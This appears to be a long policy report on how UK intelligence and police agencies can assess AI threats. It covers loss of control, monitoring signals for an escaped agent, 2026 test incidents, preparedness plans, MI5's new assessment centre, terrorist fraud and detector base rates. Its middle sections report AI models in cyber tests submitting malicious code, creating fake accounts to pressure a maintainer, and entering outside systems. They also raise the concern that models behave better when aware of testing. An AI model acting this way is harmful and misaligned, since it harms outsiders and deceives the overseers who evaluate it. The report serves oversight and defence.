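This warning is carefully limited, and no event could show it to be wrong. "Reckless" is a judgement about what MI5 ought to do, which is fair if ignoring the subject would save very little. At that stage McCallum committed MI5 only to "thinking deeply". A minister who wanted a particular budget or power would need evidence beyond this statement.

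Lord Fairfax quoted the warning in a question for a House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026, asking what the government was doing to keep advanced AI controllable. The Lords Library's debate briefing said experts agreed that current systems could not undermine human control, but disagreed about when, if ever, active loss of control would become a significant risk. That was a fair summary of the position at the end of 2025, before the incidents of 2026.

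On 13 October 2026 McCallum went further and, Reuters reports, treated AI as a risk in itself, separate from its misuse by terrorists and states. He said people had no historical experience of an actor "smarter than we are", which could be "capable of out-thinking us". *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026) reports that in the same speech he cited his 30 years of soberly assessing threats and said he was "not easy to alarm".

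These two remarks are hard to reconcile. His experience is a good reason to trust his judgement of terrorists and spies, but if nobody has experience of an actor smarter than people, neither does MI5. Describing the threat as smarter than people can also mislead planners about what to prepare for, because an AI system may escape human control without being smarter, by acting faster than people can follow or where nobody is looking.

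The day before the speech, the government had announced some preparations. Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) covers three that bear on loss of control:

- The government will explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the wider regime to protect essential services, such as hospitals and utilities, from AI risks that include loss of control.
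- The National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute (AISI) are working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents.
- The government will look at how organisations could identify and report near misses.

Most of this is a promise to study the problem. The government has not said what counts as a near miss, who must report one or what happens to those who don't. It plans to work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and operators.

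Near misses are still worth collecting because, like failed terrorist plots, they are probably more common than disasters. If 50 hospitals reported that staff had caught an AI agent exceeding its permissions in time, analysts could look for a common cause before any patient was harmed. They would have to ignore the rise in reports just after a reporting rule took effect, since the rule itself would cause much of it.

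A reporting duty that covered only essential services, such as hospitals and utilities, would have missed the best-documented incidents so far, which happened while AI companies and evaluators were testing models.

### What fails without intent, affiliation and communications

Intelligence work depends heavily on what people want, whom they know and what they tell each other. An officer can recruit a plotter's friend, read a group's messages with a warrant, or infer a group's likely target from its ideology. Bollinger and colleagues asked how well these methods work when the threat is an AI system. They interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, open-source investigation and AI safety, and applied the Diamond Model, which analysts use to describe computer intrusions.

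The Diamond Model has four corners: the adversary, its capability, its infrastructure (such as servers and accounts) and the victim. An analyst who knows one corner uses it to find the others. For example, if two companies suffer attacks from the same server, the same group may be responsible. Bollinger and colleagues chose the model because it is built around what analysts can observe and still works when some corners are unknown.

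They applied it to two imagined cases. In one, an agent inside an AI laboratory copies itself to outside computers and gathers money and computing power. In the other, a defence ministry gives an AI system authority over military supplies. Over six months, the system reroutes supplies in ways commanders never intended, while giving them explanations that they accept. The table compares these cases with a human group.

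| Corner | Criminal hackers | Agent that escapes a laboratory | System that a ministry deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | People with motives, associates and records | No associates, but a developer and a training history | Known to everyone |
| Capability | Limited by skill, time and money | Grows with computing power | Comes with the access the ministry granted |
| Infrastructure | Rented servers and bought tools | Outside computing services and accounts | The ministry's own systems |
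| Victim | Chosen, usually for money | Whoever owns the resources it takes | The ministry itself |

An escaped AI agent gives analysts little of the information they usually gather about an adversary. It has no friends they could recruit as informants and no ideology they could study. Its training shaped whatever goal it has, and even its developer may not be able to identify that goal. Investigators can trace the agent to the company that built it, but this link weakens as the agent moves to computers of its own. They also have little time, because an agent could do in hours what takes a human group weeks.

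The ministry's system departs from the model in a different way. The victim is also the operator, the system has gained no unauthorised access, and there may never be a single incident to investigate. People who understand military supply have to judge whether the system's decisions still serve the ministry.

One open-source investigator told the researchers that comparison with human threats was "more restrictive than helpful". Analysts studying even an unknown group of Russian hackers can draw on decades of writing about what the Russian state wants, but they have no such background for a rogue agent. Bollinger and colleagues reply that this is much less true of the ministry's system, which has a contract, a stated purpose and a chain of command. For systems inside institutions, then, context exists, but analysts need access to use it.

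Attribution changes too. After an ordinary cyberattack, analysts try to identify who did it. After a suspected loss of control, they first have to establish whether the system acted on its own, a hacker directed it, it was operating normally in unusual conditions, or the incident was a stunt. The answer affects who responds, so mistaking a hostile state's operation for an engineering fault, or the reverse, would be a serious mistake.

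### Which public signals to watch

Bollinger and colleagues list 12 traces that a system outside human control might leave, and give three kinds of monitoring priority:

1. Collecting conversations that users have posted online in which an AI system deceived them or ignored instructions.
2. Looking for unexpected outside connections or copies of a system, using public records of internet addresses and security certificates.
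3. Comparing what a system tells its operators with what it actually does.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has already used the method of collecting conversations. It examined more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026 and found 698 credible incidents related to "scheming", in which an AI system appears to pursue a goal while avoiding oversight. That is about one incident per 260 transcripts, but people share conversations because something odd happened in them, so the rate in ordinary use is probably far lower. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, which could reflect worse behaviour, more people using agents, or more interest in posting such stories.

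The case for public monitoring of outside connections is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. In the summary, Bollinger and colleagues say all three priorities can work with existing open-source methods and without help from AI companies. Yet they rate the feasibility of spotting unexpected connections as low unless regulators provide access to private data. They also have high hopes for watching traffic to the few companies that run the most capable models, because an agent built on one of those models must contact them to work. This traffic is worth watching, but the companies and cloud providers hold most of the data on it.

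The signals for the ministry's system are in ordinary paperwork. Purchases may shift towards fewer suppliers, contract changes may widen the system's role, or executives may start to call decisions "AI-driven" instead of "AI-assisted". Journalists and auditors can check for these changes, though a cheaper supplier or a corrupt official could produce the same pattern.

The researchers also interviewed three specialists about how to tell an AI system that acts alone from one under human direction. All three considered a system's output the best guide. Signs of a system acting alone include doing far more than a task requires and using very advanced methods for a trivial goal. But an agent may be just as thorough when a criminal gives it a simple order, so excessive thoroughness is much stronger evidence that AI did the work than that no person asked for it.

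### What AI agents have done so far

*Signals in the Noise*, published on 23 June 2026, had no confirmed case of loss of control on which to test its methods. Within weeks there were several incidents to consider, although none was a loss of control in the strongest sense.

The most serious incident happened at AISI in July 2026, during tests of whether models could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time, and the models ran without the normal safeguards against hacking. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code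 to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI says it caused no real-world harm.

Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) gives figures from AISI's first report. AISI reviewed 122 runs of the test by several models, and an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in ten of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

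Mythos 5 took such action in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. If those runs are among the 122, the other models did so in one of 79. Analysts never have figures like these for terrorists, who cannot be put in the same situation repeatedly. An analyst can use Mythos 5's rate in place of intent, as an estimate of how often the system will do harm when it has the opportunity. But with only 43 runs, chance alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The rate also comes from one hacking exercise with the safeguards off, so multiplying it by the number of people who use Claude would not show how much harm to expect.

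AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though to a lesser degree. An honest mistake about what was real therefore does not explain all of the model's behaviour.

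Newer models behaved better in tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. Training may have improved, or the models may have been more aware that they were being tested. If awareness is the reason, the results could understate how badly the models would behave in real use, so an analyst should have low confidence in a better score until the reason is known.

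In four other incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that one outside partner had built all the tests. The instructions told the models they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. These cases are closer to an accident in test design than the AISI case is, but they still show that a model can enter a real organisation's systems without anyone intending it.

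Anthropic found three of the four incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some relevant material, and the fourth incident, from January 2026, came to light only in August. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no other case as serious. Most of those runs gave the model no chance to reach the internet, so one in 120 million is not a reliable estimate of how often such incidents happen. OpenAI has also had incidents, and Constantin reports that the company told MPs on 13 October 2026 that more might come to light.

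The incidents show that AI systems can harm outsiders without a person telling them to. They do not show an agent keeping itself running against its operators' wishes, gathering its own resources or resisting being switched off. The people running the tests could examine what had happened and change their systems, so the incidents count as deviations on the scale used by Stix and colleagues.

The incidents were also a first test of public monitoring, with discouraging results. AISI's staff found theirs by watching their own systems, and Anthropic found its four in its own records. The maintainer of the software project could see suspicious code and unfamiliar accounts, but would have struggled to tell an AI system from a human hacker.

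### Should security services prepare now?

In 2024 Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) urged the US government to prepare for AI emergencies, including loss of control, by borrowing from fields such as counterterrorism and pandemic planning, where people prepare for threats whose form and timing they don't know. The case for security services to start now can be set out in five premises:

1. An AI system that people could not readily stop might do serious harm to the country.
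2. The chance of this is too high to ignore.
3. Once an incident had begun, there would be too little time to decide who should do what.
4. Some preparations cost little compared with the harm they could prevent.
5. Security services can contribute something that AI companies and other agencies cannot.

The first premise holds for a system with access to power grids, weapons or finance, but not for one that can only write text for a careful reader. The harm a country risks therefore depends partly on what its institutions connect to AI.

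The incidents of 2026 support the second premise, but they do not establish the probability of loss of control, and there is no agreed estimate. A sceptic can fairly ask why MI5 should move an investigator from a known plot to a threat that no one can quantify.

One reply is to work out how likely an incident would need to be to justify preparing for it. Suppose a response plan and regular exercises cost £10 million a year and would prevent a tenth of the damage from a £50 billion incident. They would save £5 billion if the incident happened, so they would be worth their cost if its yearly chance were above 0.2%. A minister may be able to judge whether the chance is above that figure without knowing the exact chance.

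The weakness of this reply is that the damage is as uncertain as the probability. If the damage were £5 billion, the threshold would rise to 2%, and anyone who imagines a large enough catastrophe can justify almost any expense. It is safer to begin with measures that would be useful whatever the cause. A hospital that can run on paper for two days can cope with a rogue agent, ransomware or a bad software update. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience to AI incidents should be a core part of national strategy.

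The third premise holds in only some cases. The Cabinet Office expects that a major incident involving AI agents could spread faster and wider than the emergencies governments are used to. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) describes control slipping away "gradually, and then suddenly", and in the imagined ministry the problem grew over six months. Regular audits are more useful than an emergency team in gradual cases.

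Another objection, to the fifth premise, is that engineers are better placed to deal with the problem, because they build the systems and have their own methods for studying how control fails. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply a safety engineering method that traces accidents to failures of control across a whole system, including its people and organisations. An intelligence officer has little to add on why an AI agent ignored an instruction.

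The objection holds for prevention and repair, but not for the first hours of an incident, when nobody knows whether a person is behind it. The hospital's engineers cannot find out whether a hostile state has been preparing such an attack, and the AI company cannot order other hospitals to disconnect their agents. Security services and government departments have the sources and contacts to help with both. They will be called anyway, because a loss of control may at first look exactly like a cyberattack.

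This does not make them the right people to watch all AI systems all the time. Bollinger and colleagues would give that job to an independent international body, partly because agencies that look for foreign enemies may overlook a system their own government has deployed. A search for rogue AI could also become a reason to read more of everyone's conversations with chatbots, though none of the five premises supports doing that.

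The last objection is that the threat is hyped. Kaplan, interviewed in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), disputes the predictions of doom and discusses the limits of what the rogue-agent incidents showed. Some of the specialists interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues were suspicious of the AI industry, because a story about a system "going rogue" is also an advertisement for its power. They cited a social network supposedly for AI agents, where people turned out to be running or directing many of the accounts.

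Hype is a good reason to grade sources strictly and to treat a company as an interested party when it describes its own model. It is a weaker objection to the AISI incident, which a government body reported itself. That body also admitted that its choices in designing the test had partly made the behaviour possible, and an institution inventing a story to impress people would be unlikely to include that.

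### RAND Europe's preparedness recommendations

On 30 July 2025, RAND Europe published a study, commissioned by the UK government, of what preparation for a loss of control should involve. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) found problems at each stage of a response. Governments and companies had no shared way to recognise the warning signs. Detection relied on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. Companies' safety frameworks did not clearly define when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Containment might fail if a system had already gained control of significant resources.

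| Stage | What governments should do | What AI developers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Agree a definition and criteria with developers, share information and track computing resources | Develop standard, reliable tests |
| Escalation | Consider mandatory reporting, and protect whistleblowers | Write escalation procedures and practise them |
| Containment | Strengthen the security of models, and encourage a culture of safety | Prepare containment measures that are fast and flexible |

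The incidents of 2026 support the concern about detection, since Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its own incidents. There has been some progress on the reporting recommendation, and the government is now considering how to collect reports of serious incidents and near misses. Officials in other countries have begun to practise for AI emergencies. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members in a simulated emergency.

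The most urgent gap is probably the lack of a threshold for an emergency response, and one can be set without agreement on how likely loss of control is. The hospital with 200 missing operations needs to know whether to call its software supplier, the police or the National Cyber Security Centre, and how long to look for an ordinary fault before calling.

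## How an assessment becomes a task for police and security services

The hospital with 200 missing operations needs a trigger, which is an agreed level of some observable sign at which a particular person takes an agreed action. Many AI threat assessments never lead to a trigger. The analyst's briefing worries the chief officer, but everyone continues the same work as before.

To act on an assessment, someone has to break its judgement into tasks and give each one an owner and a deadline. The example below is based on the fear that hoaxers with cloned voices will flood a control room with calls while a real attack happens elsewhere. The force, its figures and its deadlines are invented.

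> It is unlikely (25–35%) that anyone will overload this force's control room with AI-generated calls in the next 12 months. Our confidence is low because staff do not routinely check whether a hoax caller's voice is synthetic.

| Step | Task | Owner | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Brief the chief officer and get a decision on whether to act | Lead analyst | Day 1 |
| Information gaps | Agree which questions could change the judgement | Head of intelligence | Day 3 |
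| Collection | Answer those questions | One named person for each | Day 30 |
| Indicators | Choose the signs to count and start counting | Lead analyst and control room manager | Day 30 |
| Triggers | Approve the levels and the action at each level | Assistant chief constable | Day 40 |
| Exercise | Rehearse an overload | Emergency planner | Day 60 |
| Guidance | Issue one page to call handlers and duty officers | Control room manager | Day 75 |
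| Review | Renew, change or close the task | Head of intelligence | Day 180, or sooner if a trigger is reached |

The head of intelligence settles on four questions. How many hoax calls already use synthetic voices? How many calls can the control room take at once before genuine callers have to wait? How fast can phone companies block calls in bulk on a Saturday night? Does anyone in the region want to flood the control room with hoax calls?

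Only the question about intent calls for informants or warrants. The control room manager can work out the room's capacity from old call logs in an afternoon, and a phone company can answer the question about blocking by email. Before anyone has carried out an attack, a force can learn a good deal about its own weaknesses but little about potential attackers. Each question also needs an end date, because an officer told to "monitor developments in voice cloning" has no point at which the job is finished or can be judged a failure.

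### Indicators and triggers

A useful indicator would change if the feared attack were becoming more likely and otherwise stay roughly the same. The number of news stories about voice cloning is a poor indicator because it will rise either way. The weekly number of hoax calls with suspected synthetic voices is better, although it will jump once staff are trained to recognize such voices. The manager can allow for this by having someone recheck a sample of older recordings after the training.

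Suppose the control room gets two suspected synthetic calls in an average week, arriving at random. If the trigger is five or more calls in a week, chance alone will set it off in about 5% of weeks, or nearly three times a year. If the trigger is seven or more, chance will set it off about once in four years. But the higher trigger is slower to catch a real change. If the average rose to five calls a week, the lower trigger would go off in 56% of weeks and the higher one in only 24%.

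The right threshold therefore depends on what the force must do when calls reach it. At five calls, an analyst might have to spend an hour looking for a pattern, a small enough task to repeat three times a year without finding one. At seven, the force might have to put extra call handlers on the weekend shift.

The duty officer needs a separate trigger for the night itself, such as 20 calls in two minutes about the same place. A real shooting would produce the same pattern, so the agreed action has to be right whether the voices are real or fake. The duty officer can meet that condition by sending the nearest armed officers at once and keeping two vehicles in reserve, but not by waiting to find out which it is.

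Britain already has a national trigger for responding to terrorism, the threat level that the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre sets. Ministers "are informed of its decision", according to a UK government leaflet, so they cannot hold the level down to avoid the expense of a higher one. NHS England publishes a letter every time the level changes (*Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre UK Threat Level change letters*).

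Abigail Bradshaw, head of Australia's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, told a summit in September 2026 that the country had an early warning system for cyber threats but had not yet "formalized" one for AI (Xinhua, *Australia missing early warning system for AI threats*, 2026).

### The exercise, the guidance and the review

The emergency planner runs the exercise twice with the same 300 calls, which are all genuine in one version and all fake in the other, where the real attack is at a concert hall. Staff who rehearse only the fake version may learn to distrust frightened callers. The planner records how long the duty officer takes to decide what to do with the reserve, and how many callers with other emergencies, such as a heart attack, wait more than a minute.

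The results go into the guidance. American officials have already written for first responders about hoax threats, and JCAT, the Joint Counterterrorism Assessment Team, warns that "No single factor should be considered on its own". The warning applies here because some people who cannot speak use a synthetic voice to call for help, and a call handler who hung up on every artificial voice would eventually hang up on one of them. The page for call handlers might include instructions to treat each call as real, mark any voice that sounds synthetic, and leave the decision about the reserve to the duty officer.

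On day 180 the head of intelligence decides whether the task should continue. Unlike national threat levels, which have no expiry date, a local AI task should have one, because someone has to keep counting calls while it stays open. If the phone company can now block calls in bulk within a minute, the force can probably close the task even though voice cloning has improved.

Some of these steps are visible at national level. The NCSC judged that attackers will likely use AI against old technology in critical infrastructure by 2028, and RUSI notes that the NCSC has also published guidance on what organisations should do now. The Cabinet Office says two government pilots have helped to find more than a thousand potential weaknesses using AI, and to fix them. A water company can act on the guidance, but it would also benefit from a published indicator, such as the number of confirmed AI-enabled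 intrusions into old control systems each quarter.

### The AI Threat Assessment Centre

On 13 October 2026 Ken McCallum announced the AI Threat Assessment Centre, or AITAC, whose job is to "separate the bluster from the realities". It is part of MI5 and, Constantin reports, brings in specialists from the National Cyber Security Centre, the National Crime Agency and the AI Security Institute. It will write all-source assessments, so its analysts can consider a secret report about a plotter together with a laboratory test of the model he used.

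AITAC is MI5's third such centre. The second, JSTAT, covers espionage, assassination, interference in democracy and threats to the economy (MI5, *Joint State Threats Assessment Team*).

| Centre | Founded | Subject | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTAC | 2003 | Terrorism | 16 departments and agencies, including police |
| JSTAT | 2017 | Hostile states | Officers from many government departments |
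| AITAC | 2026 | AI | AI Security Institute, National Crime Agency, National Cyber Security Centre |

The older centres assess threats and leave investigation to others. According to MI5's *Countering terrorism*, JTAC assesses the terrorist threat and MI5 investigates it. In *2020 Statement on State-Based Threats*, Patel (2020), then Home Secretary, said that JSTAT answers to a board of senior officials from the intelligence agencies and policy departments, with MI5's director general ultimately in charge.

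JSTAT worked in secret at first. When the government confirmed its existence, Statewatch complained in *UK JSTAT existence of secret body confirmed no meaningful details provided* that the Home Office had not explained how the team was held to account. AITAC has at least been public from the start. An outside reviewer judging how well it separates bluster from real threats would need to see the claims it dismissed as well as the threats it confirmed, because a centre set up to counter hype could also dismiss a real threat.

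AITAC's remit also overlaps with those of the other two centres, because they cover kinds of adversary and any adversary can use AI. If a terrorist plans a bombing with a chatbot, the case falls to both JTAC and AITAC. One workable division would have AITAC judge how much the chatbot could add to his capability, while JTAC judges his intent and the chance of an attack.

### The case for and against a single version of the truth

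McCallum said AITAC would give the government "a single version of the truth", where departments might otherwise offer competing views. There are good reasons to want this. If the Home Office plans for AI-assisted bombings while the health department considers them unrealistic, the police may train for casualties that hospitals have not prepared to treat. A minister with several assessments to choose from can also pick the one that would cost the least to act on. And separate agencies may each hold information about a plot that looks harmless on its own, as American agencies did with some of the hijackers before the attacks of September 2001.

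Officials can reach agreement on an assessment by leaving out their doubts. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies agreed in a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most judged that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. Lord Butler's 2004 review found that the British government's public dossier on Iraq had not made clear how limited the intelligence was.

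The usual remedy is to let a body that disagrees record its own judgement in the assessment. In the Iraq estimate, the State Department's intelligence bureau recorded its view that the evidence did not show Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and it was right. But the version released to the public did not name the agencies that had dissented, so readers could not tell how much weight the doubts deserved.

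A dissent would be harder to lose if it stood directly below the main judgement, with a probability and a way to settle the matter. In this invented example, the disagreement is about models that anyone can download:

> AITAC judges it unlikely (25–35%) that police will find a downloaded model with its safeguards removed in any UK terrorism case in the next 12 months. The National Crime Agency judges it likely (55–75%), because its officers have found such models on computers seized from fraudsters. A check of computers already seized in terrorism cases is due by March and should narrow the difference.

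Departments can use AITAC's range for planning, while a minister considering an expensive measure can see who doubts that range and why. However, recording dissent lets an agency dissent from everything to avoid ever being wrong, and lets a minister quote whichever view suits them. AITAC can discourage habitual dissent by scoring dissents afterwards along with its own judgements, but it can do less about selective quotation.

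Dissent also doesn't help when everyone makes the same mistake, as the American agencies did about chemical and biological weapons. AITAC runs this risk because its contributors may all rely on the AI Security Institute's tests. Contributors should write down their judgements and main evidence before they meet, so that the chair can see how many separate sources they used. The Institute should also not make the final judgement on incidents that began in its own tests, such as the one in July 2026.

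### A paper for the people who see the fraud

Most people who will encounter a new AI threat do not read all-source assessments. The Joint Counterterrorism Assessment Team (JCAT) writes for them in its First Responder's Toolbox, a series of unclassified reference aids. Its paper of 17 June 2026 covers AI-assisted fraud that supports terrorism. Readers have to notice both the use of AI and where the money goes, and the paper's title says the problem "requires adaptability".

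Adaptability matters because old warning signs stop working. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) warns that AI tools can correct human errors in the material fraudsters produce. A bank that taught its staff to look for bad spelling now has to teach them other checks, such as asking a customer whose grandson has supposedly phoned for money whether they called him back on his usual number.

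The link to terrorism is much harder for bank employees to see. SOFX's *AI-enabled fraud now funding terror groups, INTERPOL reports* (2026) reports INTERPOL's finding that terrorist groups in parts of Africa have turned to online fraud and cryptocurrency scams. It also reports that the FBI logged 22,364 AI-linked complaints for 2025, with losses of $893 million, or about $40,000 each. If one complaint in a thousand involved terrorists, there would be about 22 such cases a year in the United States, and most bank employees would never encounter one.

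The useful task for a bank employee is therefore to stop the payment if possible, keep the account numbers, cryptocurrency addresses and messages, and report them the same day. The employee should leave the question of whether the fraudster is a terrorist to an analyst with access to intelligence, who can check whether any of the accounts belong to a known group.

Scam victims may keep quiet if they think they have committed a crime by sending terrorists money. Counter Extremism Project's *Terrorist Financing Through Scams* explains that most Western laws on terrorist finance require proof that a person gave support knowingly or intentionally, which a deceived victim did not. Officers can tell victims this. Blazakis (2026), in *AI-Age Terrorist Financing*, argues that language models could help terrorists write personalised, culturally tailored appeals for money very quickly. Donors who answer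 such appeals are a harder case than scam victims, because they may have been fooled by a fake charity or may have known what they were funding.

JCAT's papers have become more specific over time. In *Emerging Technologies May Heighten Terrorist Threats* (October 2022), JCAT told first responders that they could prepare by building awareness of how technology helps terrorists, advice that is hard to turn into a task. *Violent Extremists' Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (May 2024) covers only generative AI, and the 2026 paper covers a single kind of crime.

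JCAT states in the scope note of *Emerging Technologies and Possible Malign Uses by Terrorists* that it does not assess how soon terrorists might use the technologies, which actors might use them first, or where. That makes the paper a warning rather than a threat assessment. A fire chief could reasonably use it to add ten minutes to a training day, but not to justify buying equipment.

### What agencies need from AI companies

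An AI company can read what a user typed but usually does not know whether he has bought chemicals or whom he meets, while police may know both but not that he uses a chatbot. A War on the Rocks article arguing for shared intelligence says that private companies' dominance of advanced AI development has left a "critical gap" in understanding threats. Bradshaw likewise told the Canberra summit that agencies must work with AI companies to spot risks early.

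Agencies need two kinds of information from AI companies, with different risks. Information about methods includes new ways to get past a model's safeguards, or notice that the next model is much better at planning attacks. Companies can share this without naming any user. Information about people includes a suspect's conversations and account details. Police should normally need legal authority and a named suspect to get it, except when there is an immediate threat to life. Companies should know before an emergency which police unit to call, and that unit should have a deadline for responding.

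AI companies that send reports to police and security services also need information from them. If an informant has told MI5 which phrases a group uses to disguise its requests, a company could search for those phrases, but a leak might expose the informant. Officials have to decide what they can release, and a company that receives nothing for months may stop sending good reports.

Technology companies already cooperate through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. GIFCT (2025) describes sessions where members' safety teams discussed threats, good practice and possible joint solutions. The forum also runs a database of "hashes", digital fingerprints that let one platform recognise a terrorist video that another has found. Heath (2026) points out in *Closing the Gap*, an article for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), that this system detects pieces of content,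 not misuse of a model. It also works less well on synthetic media, because a propagandist can use AI to make a thousand versions of a video, and the fingerprint of one may not match the rest.

Heath wants the rules and tests for the most advanced AI models to address terrorism separately. He says none of the main risk frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind treats terrorism and violent extremism as a distinct risk, although OpenAI's names terrorists as possible users of biological and other weapons. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI doesn't list it either. A proposed American law would require an assessment of terrorist use of AI every year for six years, but place no duties on the companies.

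He proposes regular tests of models by terrorism specialists, permanent terrorism units in bodies such as the AI Security Institute, and a shared channel for intelligence on terrorist misuse. The channel would work like the centres through which companies in some industries already pool reports of cyberattacks. Suppose one company finds that users are getting bomb instructions by posing as mining engineers. It would report the method to the channel, and testers would check whether it works on other models. The channel would then alert the other companies, and police would learn what to look for on a suspect's phone.

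The shared channel is the strongest of these ideas, because it would help even if AI had so far made little difference to terrorism. A separate category in the companies' frameworks is harder to justify. Those frameworks mostly set limits on dangerous capabilities, while terrorism is a purpose that people can pursue with simple weapons. A company could not sensibly withhold a model because it might help someone plan a stabbing. Heath acknowledges that some scholars think the risk is overstated. He also tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic as a consultant and runs a company that turns such tests into governance advice, so he has a professional interest in more testing.

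### Ten plotters and a thousand false alarms

If companies can read conversations, they could have software scan all of them for terrorists. Suppose 10 of a chatbot's one million users are planning an attack, and a detector catches 99% of plotters and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

10 × 0.99 = 9.9 plotters flagged

999,990 × 0.001 = about 1,000 innocent people flagged

About one in a hundred people flagged by the detector is a plotter. The detector is far more accurate than the imagined screening of people who oppose AI, but it has the same problem because the base rate, the share of plotters in the whole group, is so low. Innocent users outnumber plotters by 100,000 to one. For half of the alerts to be right, the false alarm rate would have to be 100 times lower, at 0.001%.

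Suppose an officer needs eight hours to check each alert, and one false alarm in ten looks serious enough for a 200-hour investigation. Then 1,000 false alarms would take 28,000 hours, or nearly 18 officers working for a year. Many chiefs would gladly accept that workload to find ten terrorists.

But ten plotters per million users is almost certainly far too high. ICCT found only eleven or twelve publicly known plots involving AI across Europe and North America in under two years. If the same ten plotters were among 50 million users, the software would raise about 50,000 false alarms, and checking them would occupy 875 officers for a year. If it scanned new conversations every month and made fresh mistakes each time, it would raise almost 12 times as many.

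Those officers would have to leave other work. An investigator sent to question a crime novelist about her plot, for example, would be unavailable to follow a suspect whom an informant has named. In *MI5 forced to ‘pare back’ counter-terrorism work due to rogue states* (2024), McCallum calls MI5's resources "finite" and describes "uncomfortable choices" between terrorism and hostile states. Paton Walsh reported for CNN that a year later McCallum said his teams were running "near-record volumes of investigations".

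The 99% figure is also optimistic. A detector that missed one plotter in ten would still catch all eleven known plotters 31% of the time, so eleven cases are too few to establish a 99% rate. Plotters also try to hide. Police Chief Magazine's *Confronting Terrorist Innovation* notes that Islamic State published a guide in 2023 on using generative AI securely, and a detector would mostly catch people who did not follow such advice.

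Innocent people who are flagged have had a stranger read conversations that may cover their health, marriage or religion. The mistakes would more often affect students of terrorism, journalists, novelists and people frightened by the news, because they ask the questions a plotter might ask. Others might stop asking such questions. If a force keeps the names, a second alert a year later may seem to confirm the first, even if the same harmless interest caused both. Forces should delete the names of people they clear, and an outside body should check that they do.

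The same detector works much better on a small group. Suppose police have credible tips about 100 people, five of whom are planning attacks, and a judge lets them examine those people's conversations. At the same error rates, the detector flags all five plotters and probably nobody else. The false alarm rate would be higher in practice, since some of the other 95 presumably said something alarming to attract a tip. Even at 5%, the detector would flag about five innocent people, and officers could check them all within a week.

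## What forecasting research cannot tell an operational planner

Police could check 100 people for signs of plotting because they had credible tips about each one. Forecasters give probabilities for events, and the best of them are measurably good at this on some kinds of question, but they almost never name a suspect or a street.

### Scoring forecasts

Researchers often grade probabilities with the Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier. For a yes-or-no question, the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

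Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A perfect Brier score is 0 and the worst is 1. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a police force will record more voice-cloning fraud next year than this year. The score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it does and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who knows nothing can answer 50% to every question and score 0.25, so a forecaster who averages above 0.25 is doing worse than that person.

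Forecasters do not improve their Brier scores by exaggerating their confidence. If the chance of an event is 80%, a forecaster who says 80% can expect an average score of 0.16, and one who says 100% can expect 0.20, which is worse because lower scores are better. The score on a single question depends mostly on luck, so measuring skill requires an average over many questions.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Academic teams recruited volunteers to forecast hundreds of events abroad, such as elections and armed clashes. Philip Tetlock, who co-led the winning team, writes in *Superforecasting* (2015, with Dan Gardner) that the team beat an official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. Tetlock had an interest in the result, but IARPA set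 the questions.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review published in April 2026 (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues), cites the tournament as evidence that scoring forecasts can identify unusually accurate people and methods. A head of intelligence could easily copy it. Analysts would answer 50 questions a year, such as whether reported voice-cloning fraud will pass a certain number by December, and those with the best average scores would get more say in the next assessment.

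Nearly all the questions in IARPA's forecasting tournament were about events between a month and a year away, and each had a clear answer. Planners who worry about AI usually want to know about events that are further away and less clearly defined.

### A tournament about catastrophe

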